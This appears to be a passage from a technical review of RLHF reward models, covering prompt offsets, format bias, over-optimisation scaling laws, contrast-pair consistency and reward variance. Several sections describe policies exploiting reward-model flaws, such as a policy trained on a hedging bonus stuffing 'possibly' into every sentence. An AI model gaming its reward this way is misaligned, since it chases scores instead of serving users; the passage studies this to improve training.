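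On HelpSteer2, where human ratings hardly vary between prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 34% to 64% of the variance in scores lay between prompts for the six main reward models. If a share $s$ lies between prompts, dividing the reward by the overall standard deviation instead of the within-prompt one is like multiplying $\beta$ by $1/\sqrt{1-s}$, or by 1.2 to 1.7 for these models. The policy would learn less from the reward, including the parts that are correct.

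Nevertheless, offsets were not a serious obstacle in an experiment by Hu and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts. Their algorithm, which does not remove offsets, scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark. GRPO, which cancels offsets and used four responses per prompt, scored 46.8. RLOO and ReMax, which also cancel offsets, scored 44.6 and 45.1.

### When the offset carries information

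Developers also use reward models to filter training data, for example by keeping the highest-scoring 30% of responses in a large collection. This ranks responses to different prompts against each other, so an offset can determine which ones the filter keeps.

If offsets were arbitrary, subtracting each prompt's average score should improve the selection of responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. They estimated each prompt's average score from 12 separate responses generated by two small language models. They then kept the top 30% of the rated responses with and without subtracting that average.

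Subtracting the average lowered the rated helpfulness of the selected responses for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Without the subtraction, the selected responses averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. For the newer Skywork model, the drop was 0.33 points, about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. For two Claude models used as judges, the drops were 0.10 and 0.22 points.

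The loss occurs because some prompts in HelpSteer have better responses than others. About 26% of the variance in human ratings lies between prompts, and the raw scores capture some of it. Subtracting the average replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses. The new responses had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those they replaced.

A prompt's average score includes both the offset $c(x)$ and the average quality of the reference responses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the offset. But it shows that differences in score between prompts can be useful even though the Bradley–Terry loss never trains them.

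When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter reward models on HelpSteer, including each prompt's average rating in the loss made the models better at filtering, raising the helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.12 points. It also slightly lowered within-prompt accuracy, from 76.1% to 75.3%. Because within-prompt accuracy is the usual measure, a developer relying on it would have picked the reward model that was worse at filtering.

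It is unclear whether better filtering produces a better policy. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a training set once with raw scores and once with centred scores, then trained a policy with DPO on each selection. Judges saw no difference between the two policies. Each won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the starting model, so the training may have been too weak to reveal a difference.

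Keeping responses that score above a fixed cut-off is riskier than keeping a fixed share of responses. Cut-offs that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same cut-offs kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. A developer who reuses a cut-off on new prompts may therefore accept far more responses than intended.

### When the shift depends on the format

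The cancellation argument requires the offset to be exactly the same for every response to a prompt. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that what reward models learn often fails this condition. A reward model reads the prompt and response as one text. If every response to a request for an academic paper is an academic paper, the model can attach the offset to that format instead of the request. Wang and colleagues call this prompt-template bias.

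The loss doesn't penalise the bias as long as both responses in each preference pair have the requested format, because the bias then cancels. It causes trouble when the policy writes in a different format. Suppose the reward model gives academic papers a bonus and the user asks for a short brief. If the policy writes a paper on the right topic, the bonus can make it score higher than a proper brief. Only the paper receives the bonus, so this part of the prompt-free reward no longer cancels.

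Wang and colleagues give an example from a reward model based on Llama 2, in which the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. A text in the style of a technology article scored $-3.01$, and an actual advertisement scored $-3.15$. The difference is small, but with $\beta=0.1$ it would multiply the odds of the article relative to the advertisement by about four. When the prompt asked for a journal entry about the night sky, the same reward model ranked a dated diary entry second of five texts and a technology article last. The bias towards technology articles therefore seems to determine the ranking in close cases without always overriding the request.

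Their remedy adds a small output layer that predicts the average score from the prompt, and a loss term that pulls the scores of both responses towards this prediction. During reinforcement learning, they subtract the prediction from the reward. This can't change the order of responses to a prompt, because the prediction depends only on the prompt. The retrained model did rank the advertisement above the article, so the improvement must have come from the change in training.

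The evidence that the bias carries over to the policy is weaker. Wang and colleagues report having seen language models in industrial products favour particular formats after RLHF. In their own PPO runs, they measured knowledge, reasoning and conversation, but not how often the policy used the wrong format. When they used the remedy alone, scores rose on some benchmarks and fell on others.

### Would the policy ever write the wrong answer?

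The worked example assumed that the policy gives the neighbouring question's answer 10% of the time, but a capable language model will almost never say "Read-Only Memory" when asked about RAM. Reinforcement learning scores only the responses that the policy writes, so it may never encounter the reward model's mistake.

The formula for the optimum supports this objection. If the wrong answer starts at a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, a reward lead of 0.2 raises it to only 0.7%. The lead would have to be 0.69 to make the wrong answer as likely as the right one. With best-of-16 selection, the wrong answer would appear among the samples in only 1.6% of attempts. A reward model's low score on contrast pairs can therefore exaggerate the danger to a policy that rarely gives the wrong answer to begin with.

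The objection is weaker for missed requirements. When a user asks for a formal product description under 100 words that leaves out the price, a policy may often miss one of these requirements. The wrong responses in *IF-RewardBench* came from language models responding to the instruction, and reward models did little better than chance on them.

A weak matching part can do harm even if the policy never answers the wrong question, because the policy may drift towards features that raise the reward whatever the user asked. Suppose that on many prompts, the policy starts out giving a precise answer 90% of the time and a longer, more general one 10% of the time. Suppose also that the general answer gains 0.2 points for its detail and loses only 0.05 for fitting the request less well. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives the general answer 33% of the time. These numbers are invented, but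 such a choice comes up far more often than a confusion between RAM and ROM. Because the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts, a habit learned on some prompts can spread to others.

The sampling objection also depends on the policy staying near its starting point. As training makes general answers more common, the policy samples responses that were once rare, and the reward model's errors on them begin to affect training.

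Even without a harmful shortcut, a weak matching part slows learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) uses *reward variance* to mean how widely a reward model's scores vary across the responses a policy is likely to write. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) describes theory and experiments in which lower variance slowed training. If two likely responses differ mainly in how well they fit the prompt, a reward model that scores them almost the same gives the policy little to learn from. In the worked example, scoring the right answer 0.02 higher would raise its probability from 90% to only 92%.

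### What happens under stronger optimisation

The further training moves a policy from its starting point, the more the policy can exploit the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on preference pairs labelled by the gold model. They then optimised responses against a proxy and measured their quality with the gold model.

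Gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score continued to rise. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a'-b'\log d).$$

In both formulas, $a$ or $a'$ describes the early gain, and $b$ or $b'$ describes how quickly that gain shrinks. The gold score for best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=a/(2b)$. Larger proxy reward models and more training data generally produced better gold scores. A KL penalty mostly acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that the KL result may depend on their training settings.

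They also analysed a simple kind of error. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality is normally distributed too, the share of any gain in proxy reward that is real is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

When the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. Noise of this kind wastes effort but never makes quality fall. A fall in quality requires a different kind of error, such as a bonus for length that keeps growing after extra length has stopped helping. Because this bonus doesn't depend on the prompt, the policy can keep exploiting it, which makes it more dangerous than random mistakes of the same average size.

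Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in RL also fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of gold reward. Smaller policies, and policies kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't have been the only cause.

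The most direct update to Gao and colleagues' work concerns the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence from the starting policy. Beyond $K\approx\log M$, moving further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data helps slowly: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a factor of 500, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

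The experiments tested the data part of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With noise-free labels, this part of the law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model instead of training a policy, so they don't capture habits that spread between prompts.

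The theory behind the law also leaves out confusion between prompts. In it, each response has one fixed quality and is either relevant or irrelevant to each prompt, and the policy can choose only among relevant responses. It could never answer a question about RAM with an answer about ROM. The limit Aouad and colleagues describe therefore applies even when relevance is judged correctly, and a reward model that also misjudges relevance could do worse.

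Developers can counter over-optimisation by collecting new human judgements as the policy changes and retraining the reward model on them. The new comparisons then include responses the policy has started to write, such as long general answers that miss the request. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

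## What happened when policies were trained on more and less consistent rewards?

Shen and colleagues trained two policies, each against a different reward model, and people preferred the one trained against the more consistent reward model by 42% to 31%. But they compared only two training runs, and the more consistent reward model had also seen extra data. Other studies have looked for a measurement of the reward model that predicts how good the trained policy will be. They found that accuracy predicts it only loosely, and the same could be true of consistency.

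### The experiment with two policies

Shen and colleagues followed the StackLLaMA recipe and split the StackExchange data into separate parts for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. They trained two policies with PPO, starting from the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and using the same settings. The first policy was trained against a standard reward model, and the second against a reward model also trained on contrast pairs built from StackExchange training questions.

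On StackExchange contrast pairs, the extra training raised response consistency from 50.1% to 60.9% and instruction consistency from 48.2% to 58.4%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs rose only from 67.3% to 67.9%. The two reward models therefore differed mostly in consistency, as the experiment required. The model with the extra training was still more than 20 points behind people working without tools.

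Human raters then compared the policies' answers to 500 test questions, with the option of calling a tie. They also judged each answer separately. To be acceptable, an answer had to address the question adequately, with no significant error and no redundant information. Three further raters with a background in computer science later repeated the evaluation. The results, in percent, were:

| | First raters | Further raters |
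|---|---|---|
| Preferred the contrast-trained policy | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| Preferred the standard policy | 31.1 | 31.8 |
| Unsure which was better | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Accepted the contrast-trained policy's answer | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Accepted the standard policy's answer | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| Rejected the contrast-trained policy's answer | 28.0 | 28.6 |
| Rejected the standard policy's answer | 26.0 | 27.1 |

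Here "contrast-trained policy" means the policy whose reward model had learned from contrast pairs.

If each question counts as one independent verdict, the 11-point lead in the first comparison has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. The lead in accepted answers is less certain. It was 8 points with the first raters and 4 with the second group, with a margin of error of about 6. Raters also rejected slightly more of the contrast-trained policy's answers. Its acceptance rate was higher because raters were unsure about fewer of its answers.

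GPT-4 also graded both policies from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of reasoning and instruction-following tasks. The policy trained on more consistent rewards scored higher, with 3.89 against 3.44 on single questions and 3.18 against 2.39 on conversations with several turns. Both policies scored low, but the difference shows that the advantage wasn't confined to StackExchange questions or to one group of raters.

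Finally, raters scored three qualities of each answer, giving 0% for no, 50% for partly or unsure and 100% for yes:

| | Standard policy | Contrast-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |

Only usefulness clearly improved ($p<0.01$). The two groups of raters agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 for relevance, 0.88 for usefulness and 0.79 for factuality (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

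### Did consistency cause the improvement?

The significance test treats the two policies as fixed and checks whether their answers would also differ on other questions. It can't show whether training another pair of policies would give the same result. Reinforcement learning depends on which responses the policy happens to sample, so two runs with the same reward model can produce different policies. Shen and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. The second group of raters judged the same two policies, so their agreement can't show whether a new pair would differ in the same way.

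*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that judging a reward model by the policy it trains is expensive and noisy, and that the result may depend on incidental choices such as the algorithm or the amount of computing power. Using the same settings for both runs doesn't remove this problem. If one reward model spreads its scores more widely, for example, the same KL penalty restrains its policy less. Shen and colleagues used an adaptive penalty, which should reduce this effect, but they don't report how far each policy moved from its starting point.

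The contrast pairs were also extra training data, so their effect could come from their quantity rather than their content. Separating the two would require a third reward model trained on the same number of extra ordinary pairs. Accuracy on ordinary pairs rose only slightly, which suggests that the extra data did little to improve the reward model in general. This favours consistency as the explanation, although the reward model may have changed in ways that neither measure detects.

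The paper also leaves unclear which standard reward model was used in the reinforcement learning run. The standard scores above come from StackLLaMA's published checkpoint, but the paper describes the model used in the run only as the "original" reward model. If it was the same checkpoint, the two reward models may also have differed in training details unrelated to contrast pairs.

The preprint and the final version differ on how the other reward model was trained. In an appendix to the preprint, Shen and colleagues say it was trained with ConvexDA, their method of replacing words in the training responses with synonyms. In the final version's appendix, they say it was trained on contrast pairs. The preprint's appendix is probably the mistake, because the preprint's main text also gives contrast pairs and the results are the same in both versions. If the preprint's appendix were right, the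 same improvement in the policy would have accompanied a much smaller change in consistency, since ConvexDA raised response consistency on StackExchange by only 3 points, compared with 11 for contrast pairs.

### Why did relevance stay the same?

Relevance didn't change when the policy was trained with a more consistent reward model. It should have risen if the standard policy had often answered the wrong question, but it was already at 92%, so there was little room for improvement. The raters also judged only whether an answer was on the right topic, so they might well have marked "Read-Only Memory" as relevant to a question about RAM.

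Usefulness is closer to what consistency should affect, because raters judged whether the response answered the question usefully and directly. In one published example, both policies gave relevant answers to whether "lemonade" is countable, but only the contrast-trained policy settled the question. It answered that the word is usually uncountable but can also mean a glass of lemonade. The standard policy answered that the word can't refer to a single glass, then recommended ordering "a lemonade" in a restaurant.

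The improvement could also have come from shorter answers. Shen and colleagues observed that the standard policy's answers tended to become less useful as they went on, and that the contrast-trained policy's answers did so less. The training text came from question-and-answer websites, and the policies sometimes imitated the whole page. In four of the six examples in the appendix, the standard policy follows its answer with invented comments or further answers from imaginary users. The contrast-trained policy does this too, but usually more briefly. Raters were supposed to reject redundant information, so a policy that stopped sooner would have done better even without understanding the questions any better.

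Contrast pairs could produce such a change by weakening the part of the reward that ignores the prompt. A rule such as "longer is better" fails for one of the two instructions in a pair, so training on these pairs should make the reward model rely less on length, and the policy should then gain less reward from writing more. If so, contrast training helped by removing a bad incentive, whether or not the reward model became good at telling similar questions apart. This explanation is speculative, since Shen and colleagues report neither the lengths of the answers nor how much the reward models favoured length. But it would explain how usefulness could rise while relevance stayed the same, even if a policy seldom answers a similar question by mistake.

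The near-constant factuality score fits either explanation. One appendix question is what value $T(z)=(az+b)/(cz+d)$ takes at infinity, and neither policy gives the correct answer, $a/c$. A reward model that can't do this calculation won't train the policy to do it, even if it can distinguish the question from similar ones.

### Do more accurate reward models train better policies?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that their best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. Since a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy, there is more reason to test the effect of consistency by training policies.

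The experiments used T5, a family of small language models, and a dataset of about 5,300 ambiguous factual questions that call for long answers. Separate reward models judged relevance, factuality and completeness. Training these for between 2 and 5,730 steps gave accuracies from 44% to 77%. The team then trained policies with PPO and used other reward models to judge the results. On all three tasks, the most accurate reward model did not produce the best policy. This includes the relevance task, which comes closest to testing consistency and where a moderately accurate reward model produced a better policy.

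The evidence is weaker than the word "paradox" suggests. The judges were themselves only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models under test. Picking the best of many noisy runs also makes a result like this likely. If twelve reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in twelve. Chen and colleagues also stopped a run when the policy moved too far from its starting point, so some policies may have been trained for less time than others.

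Accuracy on a public benchmark can also be a poor guide to performance after RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse performance after RLHF.

### A controlled test with artificial preferences

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the relationship more systematically. (This is a different team from the one behind *IF-RewardBench*.) They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and reversed a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model in turn played the part of true human preference, or gold reward, and the other nine served as imperfect substitutes. This produced 90 pairings. For each one, the team measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

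$$\mathrm{NDR}=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

$J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised against the substitute, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised against the gold reward. A value of 1 means that the substitute worked as well as the gold reward.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ selection and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models tended to give better policies, but reward models of similar accuracy could give very different ones. Best-of-$n$ is easier to predict because it only selects among responses from the starting policy, while PPO changes the policy and therefore the responses that the reward model scores.

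How well accuracy predicted policy quality also depended on the type of test pair. The next table shows rank correlations between accuracy on three sections of RewardBench and the quality of the policy on ordinary chat prompts and on Chat Hard prompts. The correlations have uncertainties of 0.04 to 0.12.

| Method and prompts | Accuracy on ordinary chat | Accuracy on Chat Hard | Accuracy on safety |
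|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$, ordinary chat | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Best-of-$n$, Chat Hard | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| PPO, ordinary chat | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| PPO, Chat Hard | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Accuracy on Chat Hard, which includes polished answers to the wrong question, predicted performance even on ordinary chat better than accuracy on ordinary chat pairs did. This is encouraging for a measure like response consistency. But accuracy on safety pairs, which have no special connection to similar instructions, predicted the policy's performance about equally well or better. Chat Hard may predict performance better than ordinary chat pairs simply because its items are difficult enough to separate good reward models from mediocre ones.

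Two other results qualify the case for contrast pairs. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of PPO when the test pair had one of the best responses and one of middling quality. The wrong response in a contrast pair answers another question, so it may be near the bottom of the ranking. If so, a near miss would be a better test than a complete mismatch. Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts or replace them with new ones of the same kind. As the share of changed prompts grew, accuracy became steadily worse at predicting the outcome of PPO. A consistency score from StackExchange might therefore be a poor predictor for a policy that trains on other kinds of prompts.

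The experiment also can't show the damage from a fault that all ten reward models share. All ten came from the same language model and the same prompts and responses, and only the labels differed. If they all ignored the instruction in the same way, the gold reward would ignore it too, and exploiting this fault would not lower the policies' scores. The experiment therefore shows only how well accuracy predicts the damage from wrong labels.

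### When two equally accurate rewards behave differently

Part of the explanation is that accuracy counts errors without regard to their kind. For the simple case that Gao and colleagues analysed, in which the learned reward is true quality plus independent noise, Wen and colleagues relate accuracy to the share of the reward gain that is real. They calculate the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple form. If $a$ is the accuracy on random pairs, then

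$$\text{real share}=\cos^2\!\big(\pi(1-a)\big).$$

About a tenth of the gain is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and nine tenths at 90%. If every error were noise of this kind, a developer would need to know only the accuracy.

The measured results didn't follow this curve closely. When one of the ten models was the gold reward, quality hardly fell however hard the team optimised against the substitutes. When another was the gold reward, quality fell with nearly all the substitutes, although their accuracies were similar. Independent noise can't cause such a fall, so these substitutes must also have contained errors that a policy can keep exploiting, which accuracy doesn't distinguish from independent noise.

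Contrast pairs could help distinguish them if researchers also counted how often the same response scores higher under both instructions, which happens when a preference that doesn't depend on the prompt determines the ranking.

### Reward variance

Ranking also ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that this can make training slow even when every comparison is correct. The time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward grows at least in proportion to

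$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where the variance is taken over responses that the starting policy writes to the same prompt. If the variance falls to an eighth, this lower limit on the training time doubles.

To test the theory, the team used ArmoRM as a stand-in for true human preference. They trained five reward models on its judgements, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did.

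| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The team trained policies against each of these rewards three times. The reward model with the perfect ranking improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on ArmoRM, which the team used to judge the policies. With longer training, the imperfect reward models stopped helping sooner, and some could start to make the policy worse.

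Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The negative sign is largely due to the artificial model with squeezed scores, and the paper warns that the relationship may look different with other reward models. The best predictor was an average of variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94. Six reward models are too few for the exact figures to be reliable, but combining the two measures makes sense because a policy needs a signal that is both strong and correct.

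A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. The least accurate reward model, with a RewardBench score of 65, had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own reward, but those gains didn't carry over to true quality. The best reward model depended on the starting policy, so no single score could have ranked all four correctly for every policy.

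The same reasoning applies to consistency, which also measures only which score is higher. A reward model could rank every contrast pair correctly but by a tiny margin, which would give the policy almost nothing to learn from. It could also separate "Random Access Memory" from "Read-Only Memory" clearly and still give nearly the same score to all the answers the policy writes. To predict training results, a consistency test would have to measure how far apart the scores are on the policy's own responses, as well as which is higher.

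### What the newer benchmarks add

Some later benchmarks were checked against actual use. *RM-Bench* (2024) used reward models to select among a 13-billion-parameter policy's responses to programming and mathematics problems. In this best-of-$n$ selection, reward models with higher benchmark scores chose better responses.

Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models on RewardBench 2, including many they had trained themselves. The benchmark score correlated strongly with the results of best-of-$n$ selection. For PPO, the score was useful but not enough to choose a reward model. A policy could do much worse when the reward model came from a different family of language models than the policy, even if that reward model had a higher score.

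In the experiment with two policies, Shen and colleagues built the policy and both reward models from LLaMA-7B, which is the favourable case. A more consistent reward model from another family could make the policy worse overall if the harm from its mismatch with the policy outweighs the benefit of consistency.

The Focus section of RewardBench 2 is the part most like a contrast test. A language model changes a user's prompt slightly, and the responses to the altered prompt serve as wrong answers to the original. But Focus contributes only a sixth of the overall score, so the correlation between that score and policy quality doesn't show that Focus alone predicts policy quality. Most strong reward models also pass Focus, so it can rule out a bad reward model but can't do much to rank the good ones. Of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, 17 score above 90% on Focus, while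 their scores for following precise instructions range from 35% to 66%.

### Differences that teach the wrong thing

High variance is useful only if the scores differ for good reasons. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that popular reward models give very different scores to equally good answers. When asked to score answers to a request for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner, an early Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, got −18.8.

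The argument can be written as a split of the reward variance for one prompt. If $u$ is the true quality of a response, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid u]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid u)\big].$$

The first term comes from differences between better and worse responses and helps the policy improve, while the second comes from differences among equally good responses and teaches the policy unintended preferences.

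The Wimbledon scores also show how such preferences could interfere with consistency. If the prompt asked for a winner of the men's doubles, Farah would be right and Djokovic wrong. Any general preference for the more famous name would favor the wrong answer, and the part of the reward for matching the prompt would have to outweigh it. Both names are correct answers to the original question, so a consistency test, which compares only right answers with wrong ones, would never measure the gap between their scores.

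Viswanathan and colleagues tested four popular reward models on the Ties section of RewardBench 2, where several answers are correct. They counted two scores as equal if they were within a tenth of the normalised spread for that prompt. The models scored a correct answer clearly above an incorrect one in 93% to 99% of comparisons, but they scored two equally good answers as equal only 35% to 45% of the time.

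To fix this, they sort the responses to a prompt into groups and give every response in a group the same reward. To form the groups, they run the reward model four times, each time with small random parts of the network switched off, and measure how much each score varies. Responses whose scores probably differ by less than a set amount go into the same group, and the groups receive whole-number rewards in order.

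One of their experiments is close to a controlled test of a reward that doesn't depend on the prompt. They built preference data in which most pairs contained one response that followed a precise instruction and one that didn't. In the remaining pairs, both responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used cautious words such as "possibly" and "maybe". These pairs made up 10% of the data for one reward model and 20% for another, and they rewarded hedging whatever the prompt asked for.

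Policies trained against these reward models first became better at following instructions and then worse. With 20% hedging pairs, the policy heavily exploited the bonus for hedging. At first, it answered a riddle by saying the solution was a casino, possibly a nightclub or a bar. After more training, it put "possibly" into one sentence after another. With 10%, hedging didn't become excessive, but performance still declined. In both cases, grouping the scores largely preserved the policy's ability to follow instructions, over three runs each.

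This experiment is direct evidence that a modest prompt-free preference can damage a policy, and that a stronger one does more damage. The policies drifted towards the easier source of reward even though the reward models had learned to recognise correct responses. But the team varied a planted preference for hedging, not the ability to tell similar prompts apart, so the experiment supports but does not test the idea that contrast training may have helped by weakening prompt-free incentives.

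Viswanathan and colleagues also used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy against the four popular reward models, with either raw or grouped scores. They compared the results on three benchmarks, using two KL penalty settings and three random seeds. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. One standard deviation over three seeds is a lenient standard, and the averages are unstable because a few runs with each kind of score collapsed.

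Grouping reduces consistency because a near miss that scores only slightly below the right answer may end up in the same group, leaving the policy no reason to prefer the right one. For GRM, one of the four reward models, grouping cut the share of correct answers placed clearly above incorrect ones from 97% to 83%. Yet under the weaker KL penalty, training on GRM's raw rewards lowered the policy's score on a mathematics benchmark from 47.2% to 39.5%, while training on its grouped rewards lowered the score only to 45.9%.

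## How can a reward model be made to use the instruction?

Training a scalar reward model on more contrast pairs helped more than any other method researchers have tested on such pairs. It raised response consistency from 53.6% to 64.2%, so the reward models still got more than a third of the pairs wrong. Most later methods use data that is easier to collect, such as responses to unrelated prompts, and their published results come mainly from general benchmarks. Those results show that reward models became harder to distract, but not whether they can distinguish similar instructions, such as a question about RAM and one about ROM.

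A remedy can strengthen the matching part of the reward or weaken the prompt-free part. Suppose, as in an earlier invented example, that the right response gains 0.3 points over a good answer to a very similar instruction, and that the prompt-free parts vary with a standard deviation of $s$. Response consistency is then

$$C_{\mathrm{res}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3}{s\sqrt2}\right).$$

With $s=1$, the reward model ranks 58% of pairs correctly. Halving $s$ or doubling the 0.3 raises this to 66%. To reach the 96% that people achieved with search tools, the ratio of the 0.3 to $s$ would have to be about eight times as large.

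### Training on contrast pairs

Shen and colleagues applied their similarity search to the training portion of each dataset and added the resulting contrast pairs to the ordinary preference pairs. This takes no new human labels, because each instruction already has a response that people preferred. A contrast pair can supply two comparisons for the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x_A,y_A)-r(x_A,y_B)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\log\sigma\big(r(x_A,y_A)-r(x_B,y_A)\big).$$

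The left-hand comparison uses the same instruction for both responses, so the prompt offset cancels. A preference for longer responses helps under one of the two instructions and hurts under the other. The right-hand comparison scores the same response under both instructions. This cancels the part of the reward that doesn't depend on the prompt, so only the match and the prompt offsets can lower the loss.

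The next table compares this remedy with two others from the same study, ConvexDA and RewardFusion. All figures are percentages averaged over the four datasets.

| | Ordinary preference pairs | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.6 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| RewardFusion | 75.9 | 55.6 | 53.2 |
| ConvexDA | 76.1 | 56.5 | 53.7 |
| ConvexDA and RewardFusion | 76.2 | 57.3 | 54.1 |
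| Training on contrast pairs | 76.6 | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| People without tools | – | 82.8 | 81.7 |

Training on contrast pairs improved response consistency on every dataset, by 8 points on Twitter, where it had been highest, and by 13 on RealSumm, where it had been lowest. Shen and colleagues call these gains "unfair" because the reward models were trained on examples in the same format as the test. A fairer test would use other kinds of responses that nearly fit the instruction, such as ones that break a single requirement. People also preferred the policy whose reward model had been trained on contrast pairs, which is some evidence of a practical benefit, but that experiment compared only two training runs.

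The method needs a dataset with many similar instructions. It also produces a wrong label when a response suits both instructions in a pair. Such labels can't be common in these four datasets, because people with tools agreed with the benchmark 96% of the time.

### Synonyms and averaged scores

Shen and colleagues designed ConvexDA and RewardFusion to work without knowledge of the test format. ConvexDA changes the training data. For each preference pair, it replaces words in the responses with synonyms to produce five altered versions. SimCSE turns each version into an embedding of 768 numbers, and a standard statistical method reduces these to two, making each version a point on a plane. One version at a corner of the convex hull, the tightest outline around the points, replaces the original in training, on the theory that the outermost versions represent the variety best.

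On the translation data, this method worked about as well as training on all five versions (59.9% against 60.0% response consistency). Shen and colleagues say that it adds no training overhead, but they measured its training time at 1.8 times the standard, compared with 1.89 times for all five versions.

RewardFusion leaves the reward model alone and changes how it scores. It searches the training data for examples whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the instruction and response to be scored. The final score is a weighted average over this set $S$, which also includes the original combination $z_0=(x,y)$:

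$$r_{\text{fusion}}(z_0)=\frac{\sum_{z\in S}\operatorname{sim}(z,z_0)\,r(z)}{\sum_{z\in S}\operatorname{sim}(z,z_0)}.$$

On the translation data, a threshold of 0.95 raised response consistency from 56.4% to 58.4%, but a threshold of 0.75 lowered it to 52.2%. At 0.75, the search accepts examples about as far apart as the two instructions in a contrast pair, so averaging blurs the difference that the test measures. At 0.95, many unusual prompts will have no close neighbour in the training data, so their scores will stay the same. Each new response also requires an embedding and a search.

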